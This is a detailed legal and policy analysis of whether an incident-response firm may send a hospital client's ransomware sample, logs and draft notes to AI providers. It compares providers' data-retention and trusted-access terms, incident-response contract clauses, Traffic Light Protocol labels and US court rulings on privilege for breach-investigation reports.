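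On September 1, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a form of customer-held log, and offered eligible customers ZDR on the Fable models until it was ready. This was a retreat, which *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributed to pressure from business customers. The headline overstates the change, because retention is still the default for covered models and the interim offer is limited to the Fable models and to customers' "own internal business applications". Anthropic can also change or withdraw the offer, including in response to misuse.

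On Bedrock, interim ZDR ends on December 31, 2026, after which AWS will store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days. AWS says the plan is for the safeguards programme to let customers supply their own storage and encryption keys, but as of early December Anthropic had not made the programme generally available. A firm using Bedrock could begin the hospital's investigation under ZDR in mid-December and finish it in January, using the same model, with AWS storing its traffic.

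### Claude through a cloud company

AWS's terms for Fable have changed so much since June that early reports about them are now misleading. In its launch notice, AWS told customers that once they opted in, "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) explained that with every earlier model on Bedrock, prompts had stayed inside AWS and the model's developer never saw them. Bedrock had passed customers' legal and security reviews because of this guarantee. Security analysts at Securosis complained that AWS had stopped being a neutral broker and become a "passthrough", but acknowledged that the data-sharing requirement came from Anthropic.

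AWS itself now stores and reviews the material. AWS's *Data retention* calls the June sharing mode "legacy" and says that choosing it does not send content to the model's developer. A newer mode lets AWS keep Fable prompts and outputs for up to 30 days inside its own boundary, where AWS, not Anthropic, does any human review. Anthropic also says that retained data stays in AWS. The June reports accurately described the launch terms. AWS now says it does not share content "today", which leaves open whether it shared any during the summer.

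The other routes to Claude's covered models differ in ways their names do not make obvious.

| Route | Who holds the stored text | What a firm should check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Whether retention is on for the whole organisation or for one workspace |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Whether a client was told that its data stays with AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | Where the copy sits if AWS sends requests to another region |
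| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Google | Whether a trusted-access scheme adds sharing with Anthropic |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic is the data processor | Whether a ZDR customer has set up a separate Azure subscription for these models |

Claude Platform on AWS and Claude on Bedrock both run through an AWS account, but Anthropic holds the records for Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS holds them for Claude on Bedrock. A hospital that agreed to "Claude on AWS" may not know which of the two it accepted. If a firm lets Bedrock route requests across regions to find spare capacity, AWS stores its copy in the region that processed the request, which may not be the region named in the client's contract.

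On Google's platform, retained data normally stays with Google. But Anthropic instructs customers who join its trusted-access scheme there to turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location. This suggests that data from the most sensitive security work is shared more widely than data from ordinary work on the same cloud. However, the AWS case shows that a setting's name is weak evidence of what it does, so a firm should ask Google what this setting currently does.

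AWS stores less of the traffic to OpenAI's models. For most of them, it keeps only what classifiers flag, for up to 30 days of automated analysis. Compared with storing everything, that would make a large difference for an ordinary customer but a smaller one for a firm that analyses malware, because classifiers flag so much of its traffic.

These terms don't cover Google's Gemini models or Microsoft's own models. A firm that has approved Claude on either company's cloud still has to check the separate rules for that company's models.

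The firm's software suppliers may also introduce a covered model without the firm choosing it. Forrester warned that any vendor could switch on such a model overnight. When GitHub (2026) launched Fable 5 in its coding assistant, Copilot, it told customers that the model required data retention, unlike the other Claude models available there. An alert-sorting tool with a built-in AI assistant could also start using a covered model, and the analyst who pastes in the hospital's logs might never see a notice.

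### The conditions attached to trusted access

Defenders who want fewer refusals generally accept closer monitoring. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states that more powerful or permissive models should come with stronger vetting, security commitments and monitoring. This is a sensible way to limit the damage from a stolen account, but it means that a scheme built for defenders doesn't reduce how much of their clients' confidential data is recorded.

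Above Daybreak Blue, OpenAI offers a second tier, Daybreak Red, for advanced security testing and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires Red for reduced refusals on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, so a firm that only investigates breaches may have to apply for a tier designed for people who simulate them.

OpenAI approves Daybreak and ZDR separately, but links them for GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model. Using this model requires Red, a separate approval and a verified security setup. If the firm's project uses ZDR, the firm must also set up Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's version of a customer-held log, so that someone keeps a record.

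OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber participant terms also require the customer to cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties, including legal fees, that arise from any use of the customer's approved credentials in breach of the terms. The liability limits in the customer's main contract do not apply. The customer is also responsible for everything that happens under those credentials and must report suspected unauthorised use immediately.

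Suppose a thief steals the firm's key and uses it to attack a retailer, which then sues OpenAI. OpenAI could argue that the firm has to pay, with no cap, even though the firm was also a victim. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but a small firm would want its insurer to review the clause before the firm signs.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has two tiers above its entry tier: Red Team Access, for authorised attacks on an organisation's defences, and Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids. In April 2026, the application form, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention (ZDR), but organisations with a retention exemption can now use the programme under ZDR for internal work.

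The security conditions address the theft of customers' API keys. Members must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from December 15, 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived keys, even in the entry tier. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had one stolen key for three weeks. A seven-day limit would have cut that to a week at most, unless they could also steal the replacement. Unlike retention, these limits on keys don't make the data of the firm's clients less confidential.

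Anthropic says it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because they might pass the capabilities on or repurpose them. This could deny access to investigators whose commercial clients have nothing to do with such work.

### What a firm may do on a client's systems

OpenAI lets Daybreak users work on systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation to test or analyse them. Its terms also permit incident response and malware analysis. The hospital's analyst could therefore use Daybreak on the ransomware if the hospital has authorised the work, ideally in writing, and the analyst is one of the firm's own personnel.

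The firm may not give the hospital's engineers a login, put Daybreak behind a client portal or build it into a product. OpenAI bars extending Daybreak to "third-party customers, external users, customer-facing workflows, or downstream product traffic", and says it is for "approved internal use only". That last phrase probably restricts who operates the model. Read strictly, it could rule out paid client work altogether, but then permission to analyse other people's systems would have little purpose.

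OpenAI's April plan supports the looser reading. The company wrote that many smaller hospitals cannot run such models themselves and that it intended to reach them through intermediaries, including firms that manage security for others. But the plan is a policy paper, not a contract term, and OpenAI directs customers with externally facing workflows to a separate partner programme. A firm that does only client work should get OpenAI's answer in writing.

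Anthropic is more explicit about client work, which needs a separate approval that a firm can seek only after joining the programme. The hospital job would normally be a "managed service", in which the firm's staff operate the model. The firm must describe how the service runs, confirm six security commitments, name a company officer who signs off and accept a partner addendum. Anthropic aims to decide in about a week, which is too slow for a firm that applies on the night of the attack. Serving a client without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

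Under a managed service, the client receives only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. This protects against clients gaining access to the model through the firm, but it may cause problems in litigation. The hospital's lawyers hired the firm and may want the full exchange with the model for their file, to check how the analyst reached a conclusion. If they count as the client, giving it to them could breach Anthropic's terms.

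A firm on Bedrock faces a tighter restriction. Anthropic says Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags, which the programme requires by default, so Bedrock customers are admitted only if they have a retention exemption. This seems inconsistent with AWS's statement that its own reviewers may examine flagged Fable traffic. Perhaps AWS's review does not meet the programme's requirements or does not cover all the programme's models. The exemption is for internal use, so a firm that chose Bedrock to keep client data inside AWS appears to have no clear route to trusted access for client work.

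The firm can still use Claude for clients outside the programme. Anthropic suggests keeping client traffic in a separate workspace without trusted access, where a firm with ZDR can apply it to any model outside the covered list, such as Claude Opus 5.5. If the analyst also avoids file uploads and code containers, Anthropic keeps classifier results but no text, unless content is flagged or the law requires retention. However, the standard safeguards apply in full, and Anthropic warns that they may interrupt malware analysis. On the hospital job, the analyst might be able to use Claude for the log extracts and draft notes, but the safeguards might block the ransomware sample.

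## What incident-response contracts promise about samples and breach details

Whether the analyst may send the hospital's files to an AI provider depends first on what the firm promised the hospital. Incident-response contracts set out who may see a client's confidential information, what the firm may do with it and when the firm must destroy it. Their drafters mostly had employees, subcontractors and backups in mind, so applying the clauses to an AI provider takes some interpretation.

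### Who may receive client material

CrowdStrike, a US security company, publishes standard terms that cover both its investigations and its software. Google's *Mandiant Consulting Services Agreement* covers work by Mandiant, the incident-response business that Google bought in 2022. Palo Alto Networks' *Master Services Agreement* (2021) is a signed contract with a Washington State agency for the services of Crypsis, an investigation firm now part of the company's Unit 42 team.

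All three contracts read like the vendor's own draft, and a large client may negotiate better terms. Parts of the CrowdStrike text are also old, since it still relies on Privacy Shield, an EU-US data-transfer arrangement that the EU's top court struck down in 2020. However, CrowdStrike (2024) used some of the same definitions in its terms for UK public buyers.

| | CrowdStrike | Google (Mandiant) | Palo Alto Networks, 2021 |
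|---|---|---|---|
| What is confidential | Non-public information that is marked or plainly confidential, including what the client holds for others | All data the client provides for the work | "Any non-public information of any form" obtained during the work |
| Who may receive it | Staff, affiliates, contractors and advisers who need it and accept equally strict terms | Much the same group, or anyone the client approves in writing | No "third parties", with no stated exception for subcontractors |
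| Destruction | On written request, except compliance copies and automatic backups | Left to a separate data-processing addendum | At the end of the contract or on request, except copies kept for compliance or by law |
| Malware and indicators | Not confidential unless they identify the client or contain personal data | Indicators belong to Google | Indicators belong to the firm |
| Usual limit on damages | Fees for the service | Fees for the previous 12 months | Fees for the previous six months |

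Under the first two contracts, the firm may send confidential information to an AI provider only if the provider needs it and accepts confidentiality terms at least as strict as the firm's own. The provider plainly needs to process the log extracts to answer the analyst's question, but a reviewer who opens the stored copy three weeks later to check for misuse does not need it for the hospital's investigation. Neither clause specifies what the recipient must need the information for, so the provider could argue that it can't offer the model safely without such reviews. The hospital's lawyers would probably take the need to mean work on the hospital's case.

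The second test, whether the provider has accepted equally strict terms, is harder to pass. Anthropic may keep flagged text for two years, and OpenAI sets no maximum. Neither incident-response contract lets the firm keep a client's files to police other people's conduct, so a provider that reserves that right fails the test. CrowdStrike also promises to notify a client within 72 hours of learning about an unauthorised disclosure. A firm with that duty needs its provider to report problems just as quickly. Standard API terms may not be enough, so the firm may have to negotiate its own.

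The Washington contract is stricter still. Read literally, it forbids the firm from sending the agency's files to a model, even if the provider keeps nothing. The firm's best argument is that the contract elsewhere provides for each side's "employees, consultants, or agents" to see confidential information, which suggests that an agent is not a third party. That argument would easily cover a freelance analyst, but it is harder to apply to a company that serves millions of customers and scans their text for its own reasons. Public buyers do not always get such strict wording. Google (2023) gave the US public sector the same need-to-know clause as its commercial clients.

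The backup exception in CrowdStrike's destruction clause may help a firm more than its drafters intended. It covers copies that automatic "archiving, back-up, security, or disaster recovery systems" create in the ordinary course, including copies held by contractors. An AI provider's 30-day misuse log is created automatically for security, so if the provider qualifies as a contractor, the firm could argue that it need not have the log deleted early. The copy would remain confidential, and the exception gives nobody permission to read it. The argument is weaker for a flagged conversation kept for two years, which looks less like an ordinary backup.

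Clients of large security vendors have already accepted something similar to misuse monitoring. CrowdStrike uses data from its clients' machines to warn and protect other customers, as long as it does not identify the client to them. Google also processes its security customers' data to improve threat detection. Those clients chose their vendor and could read its terms, but the hospital did not choose the AI provider and may not know which one the firm uses.

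A contract's promise about where data is stored may not cover incident response. Google's *SecOps Service Specific Terms* let a customer choose the region where Google stores the customer's data. The promise applies only to stored data, and it excludes Mandiant's managed services, Google's threat-intelligence product and the Mandiant retainer included in Google's Unified Security package. A hospital that needs its files to stay in one country should check that the incident-response firm's own promise covers the investigation before asking where the AI provider keeps its copy.

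### Who owns the malware and the transcript

Incident-response firms use what they learn about attackers at one client to protect the next. To do this, they rely on indicators of compromise, which are technical signs of an intrusion, such as an attacker's internet address or the fingerprint of a malicious file. Mandiant (2024) describes building indicators from leads that clients provide. The firms therefore claim ownership of the indicators, and some also claim wide rights over the malware.

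CrowdStrike does not treat malware, attackers' commands or related network data as confidential unless the material identifies the client or contains personal data. The hospital's ransomware contains internal hostnames and stolen passwords, so it would stay confidential. If the analyst removed the configuration that holds those details, CrowdStrike's terms would probably let the analyst give the rest to a model without asking anyone. The trimmed file may no longer run, but the analyst could still ask the model how the code disables backups. The same reasoning would apply to some log lines that show only what the attackers typed.

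Whether Google counts a file as customer data depends on how the client submits it. Malware submitted through Mandiant's software products is not customer data, and Google may analyze it and share it to improve its products. The consulting agreement has no such clause, and under Google's *Mandiant Consulting Services Agreement Definitions*, anything the client provides for an investigation is customer data and therefore confidential. If the hospital's engineers gave the sample to a Mandiant consultant and then uploaded the same file through a product, they would lose that protection.

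Contracts also affect who owns the new text that a conversation with a model produces. A CrowdStrike client receives only a report from an investigation. CrowdStrike owns the other materials it creates during the work, except for the client's confidential information in them. If the hospital had signed similar terms, it would have a weak claim to own the analyst's transcript but a strong claim to keep most of its contents secret. Anthropic's finished-work rule for managed services suggests the same conclusion.

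### The letter between the hospital, its lawyers and the firm

After a serious breach, the client's outside lawyers often hire the investigator, and the three parties sign an engagement letter. Typically the investigator takes instructions from the lawyers and reports to them, while the client pays. The letter also determines who can approve a disclosure, and courts later look at it as evidence of whether privilege applies.

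If the letter requires the lawyers' written approval before the firm discloses anything, the analyst can't rely on an email from the hospital's head of IT saying to use any tools that help. The lawyers act for the hospital, so they should get its agreement before approving an AI provider. The firm can't approve one on its own, even if it routinely uses the tool in its other work.

An older contract can complicate this, because many organisations sign a retainer to secure an investigator's help in advance and sign the engagement letter later. Under CrowdStrike's terms, a later order overrides the main agreement only if CrowdStrike signs it and it expressly identifies the parts it replaces. If the hospital had a retainer on those terms, a sentence in an order allowing "appropriate technology" might not change the confidentiality clause. Consent to an AI provider should therefore cite the clause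 it changes.

The published terms give little guidance on AI. In its SecOps terms, Google promises Mandiant's consulting clients that it will not train generative AI models on their data without permission. That promise does not settle whether a consultant may paste the hospital's logs into a model, or how long the model's provider may keep them. The confidentiality clauses in the CrowdStrike and Washington contracts do not mention AI. If something goes wrong, a firm that relies on those clauses will have to argue that an AI provider is comparable to a subcontractor.

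A better clause would specify how the data must be handled. It might let the firm use an AI provider only if the provider deletes all text within 30 days, no employee of the provider reads it without the lawyers' approval, and the firm turns off features that store files. Anthropic's and OpenAI's default terms would not meet the 30-day limit, because each may keep flagged text for longer. The hospital would learn this before the breach, when it could still choose another arrangement. A clause that only named an approved model would soon be out of date, because providers change their retention rules.

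The best time to agree such a clause is before an attack. Mandiant sells its retainer as a way to settle terms before a client suspects an incident. Early agreement matters even more when the contract regulates subprocessors, the outside companies a vendor uses to handle a client's personal data. Such contracts commonly require the vendor to give notice before adding a subprocessor, so that the client can object. Google gives consulting clients 30 days' notice of most material changes to its data terms. Investigators responding to a ransomware attack can't wait 30 days for permission to use a tool, and a hospital whose systems are down is in a poor position to refuse permission.

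Insurers may have more influence over these terms than any single client. Palo Alto Networks advertises that more than 70 major cyber insurers have approved Unit 42, and it honours the rates it has agreed with insurers. An insurer that keeps a list of approved firms could require each of them to disclose its AI providers and their retention periods. The insurer would have mixed motives, because faster analysis with AI lowers the cost of an investigation, but a leaked draft can raise the cost of a later lawsuit.

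### Whether a model counts as a recipient under the Traffic Light Protocol

Some of what the analyst uses comes from neither the hospital nor the attackers. Government agencies, other victims and rival security firms share warnings with one another, usually with a label from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the protocol and published the current version in 2022. The labels limit how far a recipient may pass the information:

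- **TLP:RED:** only the individuals who received it.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT:** people in the recipient's organisation who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER:** the same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know.
- **TLP:GREEN:** the recipient's wider community, but not through public channels.
- **TLP:CLEAR:** anyone.

Suppose another hospital hit by the same gang sends the analyst its notes under TLP:RED, and the analyst pastes them into a model to compare the two attacks. The case for allowing this is that FIRST wrote the labels in terms of people and organisations, and no new person has learned anything. Many security teams already receive such messages through email hosted by an outside company. If processing by a supplier's computers counted as sharing, those teams would break the rule each time they received one.

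That argument is reasonable when the AI provider deletes the text after answering. It is much weaker under the default terms, because the provider keeps a copy, its software searches that copy for signs of attacks, and a person may read whatever it flags. The other hospital's notes are full of such signs. If a reviewer opens them, the analyst has exposed them to someone outside the permitted group, which violates the label under any interpretation. An analyst who can't rule out such a review should treat sending TLP:RED material to the model as sharing it.

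AMBER+STRICT leads to the same result, because the provider is outside the firm. Plain AMBER doesn't clearly solve the problem either, because it lets a firm warn the clients it protects, and an AI provider is the firm's supplier. A firm could argue that its suppliers work as part of its organisation, but it should ask the source rather than assume this.

The labels are not contracts, though a contract can make them binding. A firm that ignores them risks mainly its reputation, and other organisations may stop sending it warnings. Only the source can relax a label, so the hospital's consent would not cover notes that belong to someone else.

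Contracts for commercial threat intelligence also restrict sharing. Google generally bars customers of its threat-intelligence service from sharing the service's content with third parties. Companies that buy the service to build into their own products may not use its content in AI models at all. An analyst who pastes a purchased report into a model to compare it with the hospital's logs could breach the firm's contract with Google, even without breaking any promise to the hospital.

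### What investigators learned from public malware scanners

Investigators faced a similar choice long before they had AI models. VirusTotal, which Google owns, runs a suspicious file through dozens of antivirus products and shares it with security companies and other users. Users agree to upload only what they want to share publicly and not to upload personal data. They also grant Google a perpetual, irrevocable licence to what they upload. This works well for common malware, since one victim's upload helps antivirus companies protect others.

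Uploading malware built for a single victim can alert the attackers, who can search VirusTotal for the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. If they find a match, they know that someone has discovered the file, and they may destroy evidence or switch tools before the investigators know how far they got. If the file contains the victim's name or passwords, like the Qilin sample that Cisco Talos described, others can read those too. Careful analysts therefore compute the hash themselves and search for it without uploading the file. They can't give an AI model only the hash, because it has to read the file's contents to explain them.

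Confidential files have leaked through both automatic and careless uploads. In 2017, the consultancy DirectDefense reported finding companies' cloud keys, passwords and proprietary software in a shared scanning service, and said a product from the security company Carbon Black had sent them there. Carbon Black replied that the upload feature was off unless customers turned it on. In 2023, a VirusTotal employee accidentally uploaded a list of the service's customers to the platform. The list held about 5,600 names, including those of people at US intelligence agencies.

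Google now sells Private Scanning, which analyzes a file without sharing it with other customers, security companies or the public. The protection ends if anyone also uploads the file to the ordinary service. Under the terms, the file still doesn't count as customer data. Read literally, the terms also still ban uploading personal data, so an analyst whose sample contains a doctor's username and password may have no clear right to use even the private version.

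A model provider's log is far less exposed than files on a public scanner. The provider does not publish prompts or let subscribers download them, so a firm that would never put a targeted sample on VirusTotal could reasonably accept 30 days of encrypted storage. But while a scanner receives only a file, a model also receives the analyst's questions and draft findings, which show what the investigators know and where the hospital is still weak. Private scanning also has a drawback that applies to AI monitoring, because a file that nobody else sees cannot help protect later victims.

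### Security products that pass client data to a model

AI features built into security products can store client material too. One feature in Google's Security Operations product answers questions using Google Search. Google stores the prompts, any context the customer supplies and the output for 30 days, and may use them to debug and test the systems behind the feature. A firm that has arranged zero data retention with its main AI provider could still leave a copy of client material with Google for those 30 days by using this feature.

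Preview features carry more risk because Google's data-processing addendum does not apply to them unless Google states otherwise. Google also tells customers not to use them for personal data. An analyst who tries a new AI feature on the hospital's logs during a busy night could easily miss that restriction.

A list of subprocessors doesn't always include every company that receives the data. If a customer connects another company's tool to Security Operations, Google does not count that company as its subprocessor and takes no responsibility for how it handles the data. The customer also promises that its use of the product will not violate an agreement with anyone else, so when the firm loads the hospital's logs, it in effect assures Google that the hospital allows this.

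Other vendors divide their terms, which makes a quick check unreliable. Palo Alto Networks publishes a separate licence supplement for its AI "Co-Pilots", which a client that reviewed only the main agreement would miss. CrowdStrike warns that some of its products, depending on how a customer has configured them, can upload suspicious files that may contain personal data. If a product like that used an outside model, the hospital's file could pass from the firm to the product vendor and then to the AI provider. The firm's promise of equally strict terms would have to hold at both steps, and the hospital would not be able to see either of them.

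Before an investigation, the firm can list the AI features enabled in its tools, ask each vendor which company runs the model, and disable any feature whose vendor won't answer. The hospital should do the same for the products on its network, because some may have sent files elsewhere before the firm arrived.

### The hospital's contract, clause by clause

The hospital's contract could contain any of the terms above. Except for the row on malware that names nobody, the table applies them to confidential material the analyst sends under a provider's default terms.

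| Promise or condition | Provider stores the text for 30 days | Provider's staff read it | Would the hospital's consent cure it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose only to contractors who need it and accept equally strict terms | Breach, unless the provider's terms are as strict | Probable breach | Yes, in writing |
| Disclose to no third party | Breach as soon as the firm sends it | Breach | Yes, by changing the contract |
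| Use only for the investigation | Arguable, since the provider scans the copy for its own purposes | Probable breach | Yes |
| Destroy on request | Breach if the hospital asks sooner and no backup exception applies | A flag may extend storage well past 30 days | Yes, if the hospital knows the longest possible period |
| Keep data in a named place | Breach if the copy is elsewhere | Possible breach if the reviewer works elsewhere | Yes |
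| Malware that names nobody is not confidential | No breach | No breach | Not needed |
| TLP:RED or AMBER+STRICT label from another organisation | Probable breach | Breach | No, only the source can agree |

Under the more permissive wording, the analyst could probably send a trimmed copy of the ransomware that night. Because the log extracts contain patients' names, sending them would require either the hospital's written consent or a provider that keeps nothing and accepts strict terms. The draft notes would need the lawyers' approval as well. Under the Washington wording, all three would need consent, even with zero data retention.

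A firm may have to disclose more information to an AI provider to clear a misuse flag. Neither Google nor its client may publicly reveal a Mandiant consulting engagement without the other's consent each time, whereas CrowdStrike may display a customer's name and logo unless the customer objects. Privately telling an AI provider which hospital the firm is helping still discloses confidential information, even though it isn't publicity. The firm can often start by disclosing less. When OpenAI's safeguards wrongly block defensive work, OpenAI asks for the error message, some technical details and a brief redacted description of the task, which the analyst can provide without naming the hospital.

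Consent also shifts risk from the firm to the hospital. CrowdStrike requires clients to guarantee that they have obtained every consent the law requires for its handling of their data, and Google also makes clients responsible for such consents. If the hospital approves an AI provider and patients object, the firm may argue that the hospital vouched for the arrangement. Although the hospital can release the firm from a promise made to the hospital, it can't waive its patients' legal protections.

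If the firm sends the files without asking, the hospital may recover little. All three contracts cap most damages at an amount based on the fees, and none lists a breach of confidentiality as an exception. CrowdStrike's terms let a client ask a court to order the firm to stop a disclosure, but the order would not erase a copy the AI provider already holds. OpenAI's trusted-access terms require a firm to cover certain claims arising from misuse of its credentials, with no limit on the amount. A firm that signed both kinds of contract could therefore owe its AI provider more for stolen credentials than it owes the hospital for exposing the breach.

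## When courts protect breach investigation reports

If the hospital agrees to the analyst's use of a model and its patients later sue, their lawyers will ask for everything the firm wrote about the breach, and the hospital will probably claim that the material is privileged. If a court would have rejected that claim anyway, the hospital lost no privilege by sending the material to an AI provider. The hospital therefore needs to know which parts of an investigation the law protects. US courts have argued over this for more than a decade, mostly in disputes about incident-response firms' reports, and they have often ordered companies to hand the reports over.

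### Two protections and the question of purpose

Attorney-client privilege does not obviously cover the analyst, who is neither the client nor the lawyer. The rule in *United States v. Kovel* (1961), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, may extend it to the analyst. Louis Kovel, an accountant employed by a law firm, refused to tell a grand jury about a client's tax affairs, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The appeals court set the contempt judgment aside. It reasoned that a client may need an accountant to explain a complicated story to the lawyer, much as a client who speaks another language needs an interpreter.

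The court also set a limit. According to the tax lawyers Golding & Golding, who quote the decision in their guide to the case, there is no privilege "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's". The *Kovel* rule therefore covers an analyst who explains server logs to the hospital's lawyers, but not technical advice to the IT department on how to remove the intruders, though the same analyst may do both within an hour.

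Under Rule 26(b)(3) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, work-product protection covers documents that a party's consultant prepares for expected litigation. It could cover an analyst's private working notes, because the rule doesn't require a document to be sent to anyone. The protection is weaker than attorney-client privilege, since an opponent can still get a document by showing a substantial need for it and no way to obtain the equivalent without undue hardship. Lawyers' opinions and mental impressions get stronger protection.

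When a document has more than one purpose, courts commonly ask whether it would have existed in much the same form if nobody had expected a lawsuit. Companies find this test hard to pass, since any hospital hit by ransomware would want to know how the attackers got in, even if it expected no lawsuit. Some courts ask only whether litigation shaped the document, while federal courts in New Jersey apply a stricter test and ask whether litigation was its primary purpose.

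Neither protection covers facts. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that privilege protects communications but not the facts in them. If remote access to the hospital's network had lacked a second login step since March, the patients' lawyers could ask the hospital's engineers about it under oath or request the system's settings. At most, the hospital could withhold the analyst's note to its own lawyers about what the missing step meant.

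According to John Reed Stark, who surveyed the rulings, the argument for protecting more than this is that executives need to manage an incident without fearing that their words will later be used against them. The argument against is that the people whose data leaked can often learn what went wrong only from the company. Judges generally start closer to the second view. They read privilege narrowly because it keeps evidence from the court, and they require the company to prove that it applies.

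### When the investigator was already under contract

Capital One, a US bank, had Mandiant on retainer from 2015. In 2019, before its breach, the bank bought 285 hours of incident-response support, including a detailed final report if an incident occurred, according to FBT Gibbons' *What's in your report?*. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed their own agreement with Mandiant. Its scope was nearly identical to that of the earlier one, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. Mandiant's report went first to the lawyers and later to many employees, the board, four federal regulators and the bank's auditor.

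In 2020, a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce the report. Litigation may well have been likely when Mandiant wrote it, but the bank could not show that the report would have been different without that prospect, because it had ordered such a report in advance. According to Debevoise's *Protecting Privilege in Cyber Incident Response* (2026), a guide from a law firm that advises companies, the judge also noted that Capital One paid Mandiant from a fund for "business critical" expenses, not from the legal department's budget.

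A similar overlap decided *In re Premera* (2017), a case about a health insurer in Oregon's federal court. Mandiant was already examining Premera's systems when it found the intrusion. Once outside lawyers arrived, Mandiant reported to them and labelled its communications privileged, but its work stayed the same. The court refused to protect that work, though it did protect some other material, such as drafts and messages that employees sent to lawyers to get legal advice. Two years later, a Virginia court ordered disclosure of a report on a breach at the insurer Dominion Dental. LexBlog groups that ruling with *Premera* and *Capital One*.

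The convenience-store chain Rutter's lost its privilege claim even though its arrangement looked better. It hired outside lawyers the same day it received two security alerts in May 2019, and they immediately hired the investigation firm Kroll. According to JD Supra's *Error No Privilege Found*, both Rutter's and Kroll understood the work to be privileged, though Rutter's paid Kroll directly. But Kroll was hired to find out what had happened and whether anyone had taken data. Bracewell's *Privilege Dwindles for Data Breach Reports* explains that the court required identifiable or impending litigation to be the main reason for the document. A company that does not yet know whether it has lost any data will struggle to show that it commissioned a report because of a lawsuit.

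These rulings create what Debevoise calls a Catch-22. Companies respond faster if the investigator already knows their systems, but a court may treat that earlier relationship as evidence that the work was routine. The hospital would face the same problem if it signed a retainer to settle its confidentiality and AI terms early. It could reduce the risk by keeping those terms in the retainer and having its lawyers sign a separate agreement after the attack. That agreement should cover different work, because signing again for the same tasks would achieve little.

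### Running two investigations

Courts have protected reports most dependably when the company ran a two-track investigation, in which one team works out what happened so that the business can recover and another helps the lawyers advise. The second team needs its own questions and its own documents. The first team's work also lets the company show the court what the ordinary business report looked like, which is evidence that companies otherwise lack.

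An early example is *Genesco v. Visa* (2014), which followed a theft of payment-card data from the retailer Genesco. One investigator examined the breach for the card companies. Genesco's general counsel separately hired another, Stroz Friedberg, to help with legal advice, and a federal court in Tennessee largely protected Stroz's work. In a federal case in Minnesota, *In re Target* (2015), banks suing the retailer Target accused it of claiming privilege improperly. Target had one team investigate in the ordinary course of business and another investigate to inform its lawyers. The court protected most of the disputed material from the second investigation but ordered Target to produce some updates its chief executive had sent to the board.

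The two-track method also benefits plaintiffs. According to the National Law Review's *Target Discovery Ruling Sheds Light on Preserving Privilege of Post-Breach Internal Investigations*, they can still obtain information about how the breach happened and how the company responded. If Target had run only the lawyers' investigation and won on privilege, the banks would have had much less information.

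Experian, a credit-reporting company, won protection for its report in 2017 without such a clear division. Its outside lawyers hired Mandiant and received the report first. The plaintiffs argued that Experian had to investigate the breach anyway, but a California federal court found that Mandiant would not have written substantially the same report without the expected litigation. The Circuit Rider, a bar-association journal, notes that the report did not go to Experian's incident-response team or to the staff fixing the problem. That was good evidence that the report was for the lawyers. The journal also describes *Maldonado v. Solara Medical Supplies*, in which a medical supplier kept its two investigations apart and the court recognized both protections.

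Experian's case was stronger because the people repairing its systems did not get the report, which is an uncomfortable result. A hospital that needs to reopen its wards can't sensibly hide the cause of an attack from its own engineers. In *Can Any Data Breach Investigation Report Deserve Protection* (2024), McGuireWoods doubts that companies can realistically pay for two entirely separate investigations or deprive their response teams of the findings. The second investigation may be a modest expense for a large retailer, but it could cost a small hospital more than the privilege is worth.

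A company also can't protect a report just by describing one investigation as two. After the law firm Clark Hill was hacked, its client Guo Wengui, a Chinese dissident, sued it. Clark Hill said that one vendor had worked on keeping the business running while another, hired through counsel, had supported legal advice. In 2021, the federal court in Washington, DC, found no evidence that the first vendor had done any work on the incident. It ordered Clark Hill to produce the second vendor's report, as Wilson Sonsini's *Court Orders Production of Data Breach Forensic Report* (2021) describes. Clark Hill had also shared the report with its IT staff and the FBI. Mukhi, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *D.C. District Court Rejects Privilege Claim for Post-Data Breach Forensic Report*, report that the court rejected both protections. On privilege, it concluded that Clark Hill had wanted the investigator's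 expertise in cybersecurity, which *Kovel* does not protect.

### Rulings since 2023

McMenamins, a chain of pubs and hotels, lost a similar argument in 2023 after a ransomware attack. Greenberg Traurig's *Privilege Under Pressure* lists the case among those in which courts assess several factors together. The investigator's report was labeled privileged, and McMenamins said its lawyers had requested the report. But neither the engagement letter nor the scope of work identified anything the investigator would do to support legal advice.

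The 2024 dispute over a breach at Samsung is more useful for the hospital, because the ruling treated one investigator's documents differently. Samsung's outside lawyers hired Stroz Friedberg under a letter stating that the work was for legal advice. Stroz produced slide presentations, a one-page analysis, a document to help explain the breach to the FBI, and a draft memorandum. The special master, a former chief judge whom the court had appointed to decide such disputes, protected only the memorandum.

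Stroz had shared the slides and the analysis with Samsung's security and business executives as well as its lawyers. The lawyers requested the memorandum after the investigation had ended and five months after litigation began, and Stroz showed parts of it only to the lawyers. Samsung had failed to show that it ran two tracks, so the memorandum's protection depended on its separate purpose and small audience. WilmerHale's *2024 Year in Review* (2025) describes how the special master derived a list of factors from breach cases across the country.

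Four months later, another special master applied that list in *Julio Antonio Perez Vieyra v. Quest Diagnostic Incorporated* (2024), a case in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey. Patients of Quest, a medical-testing company, had sued over a breach at a debt collector. They wanted 38 documents about Quest's search for their data on the dark web, where criminals often sell stolen data. Quest argued that its lawyers had directed the whole search. The special master replied that Quest's security team had been doing such searches since 2016 and that nothing showed this one was materially different.

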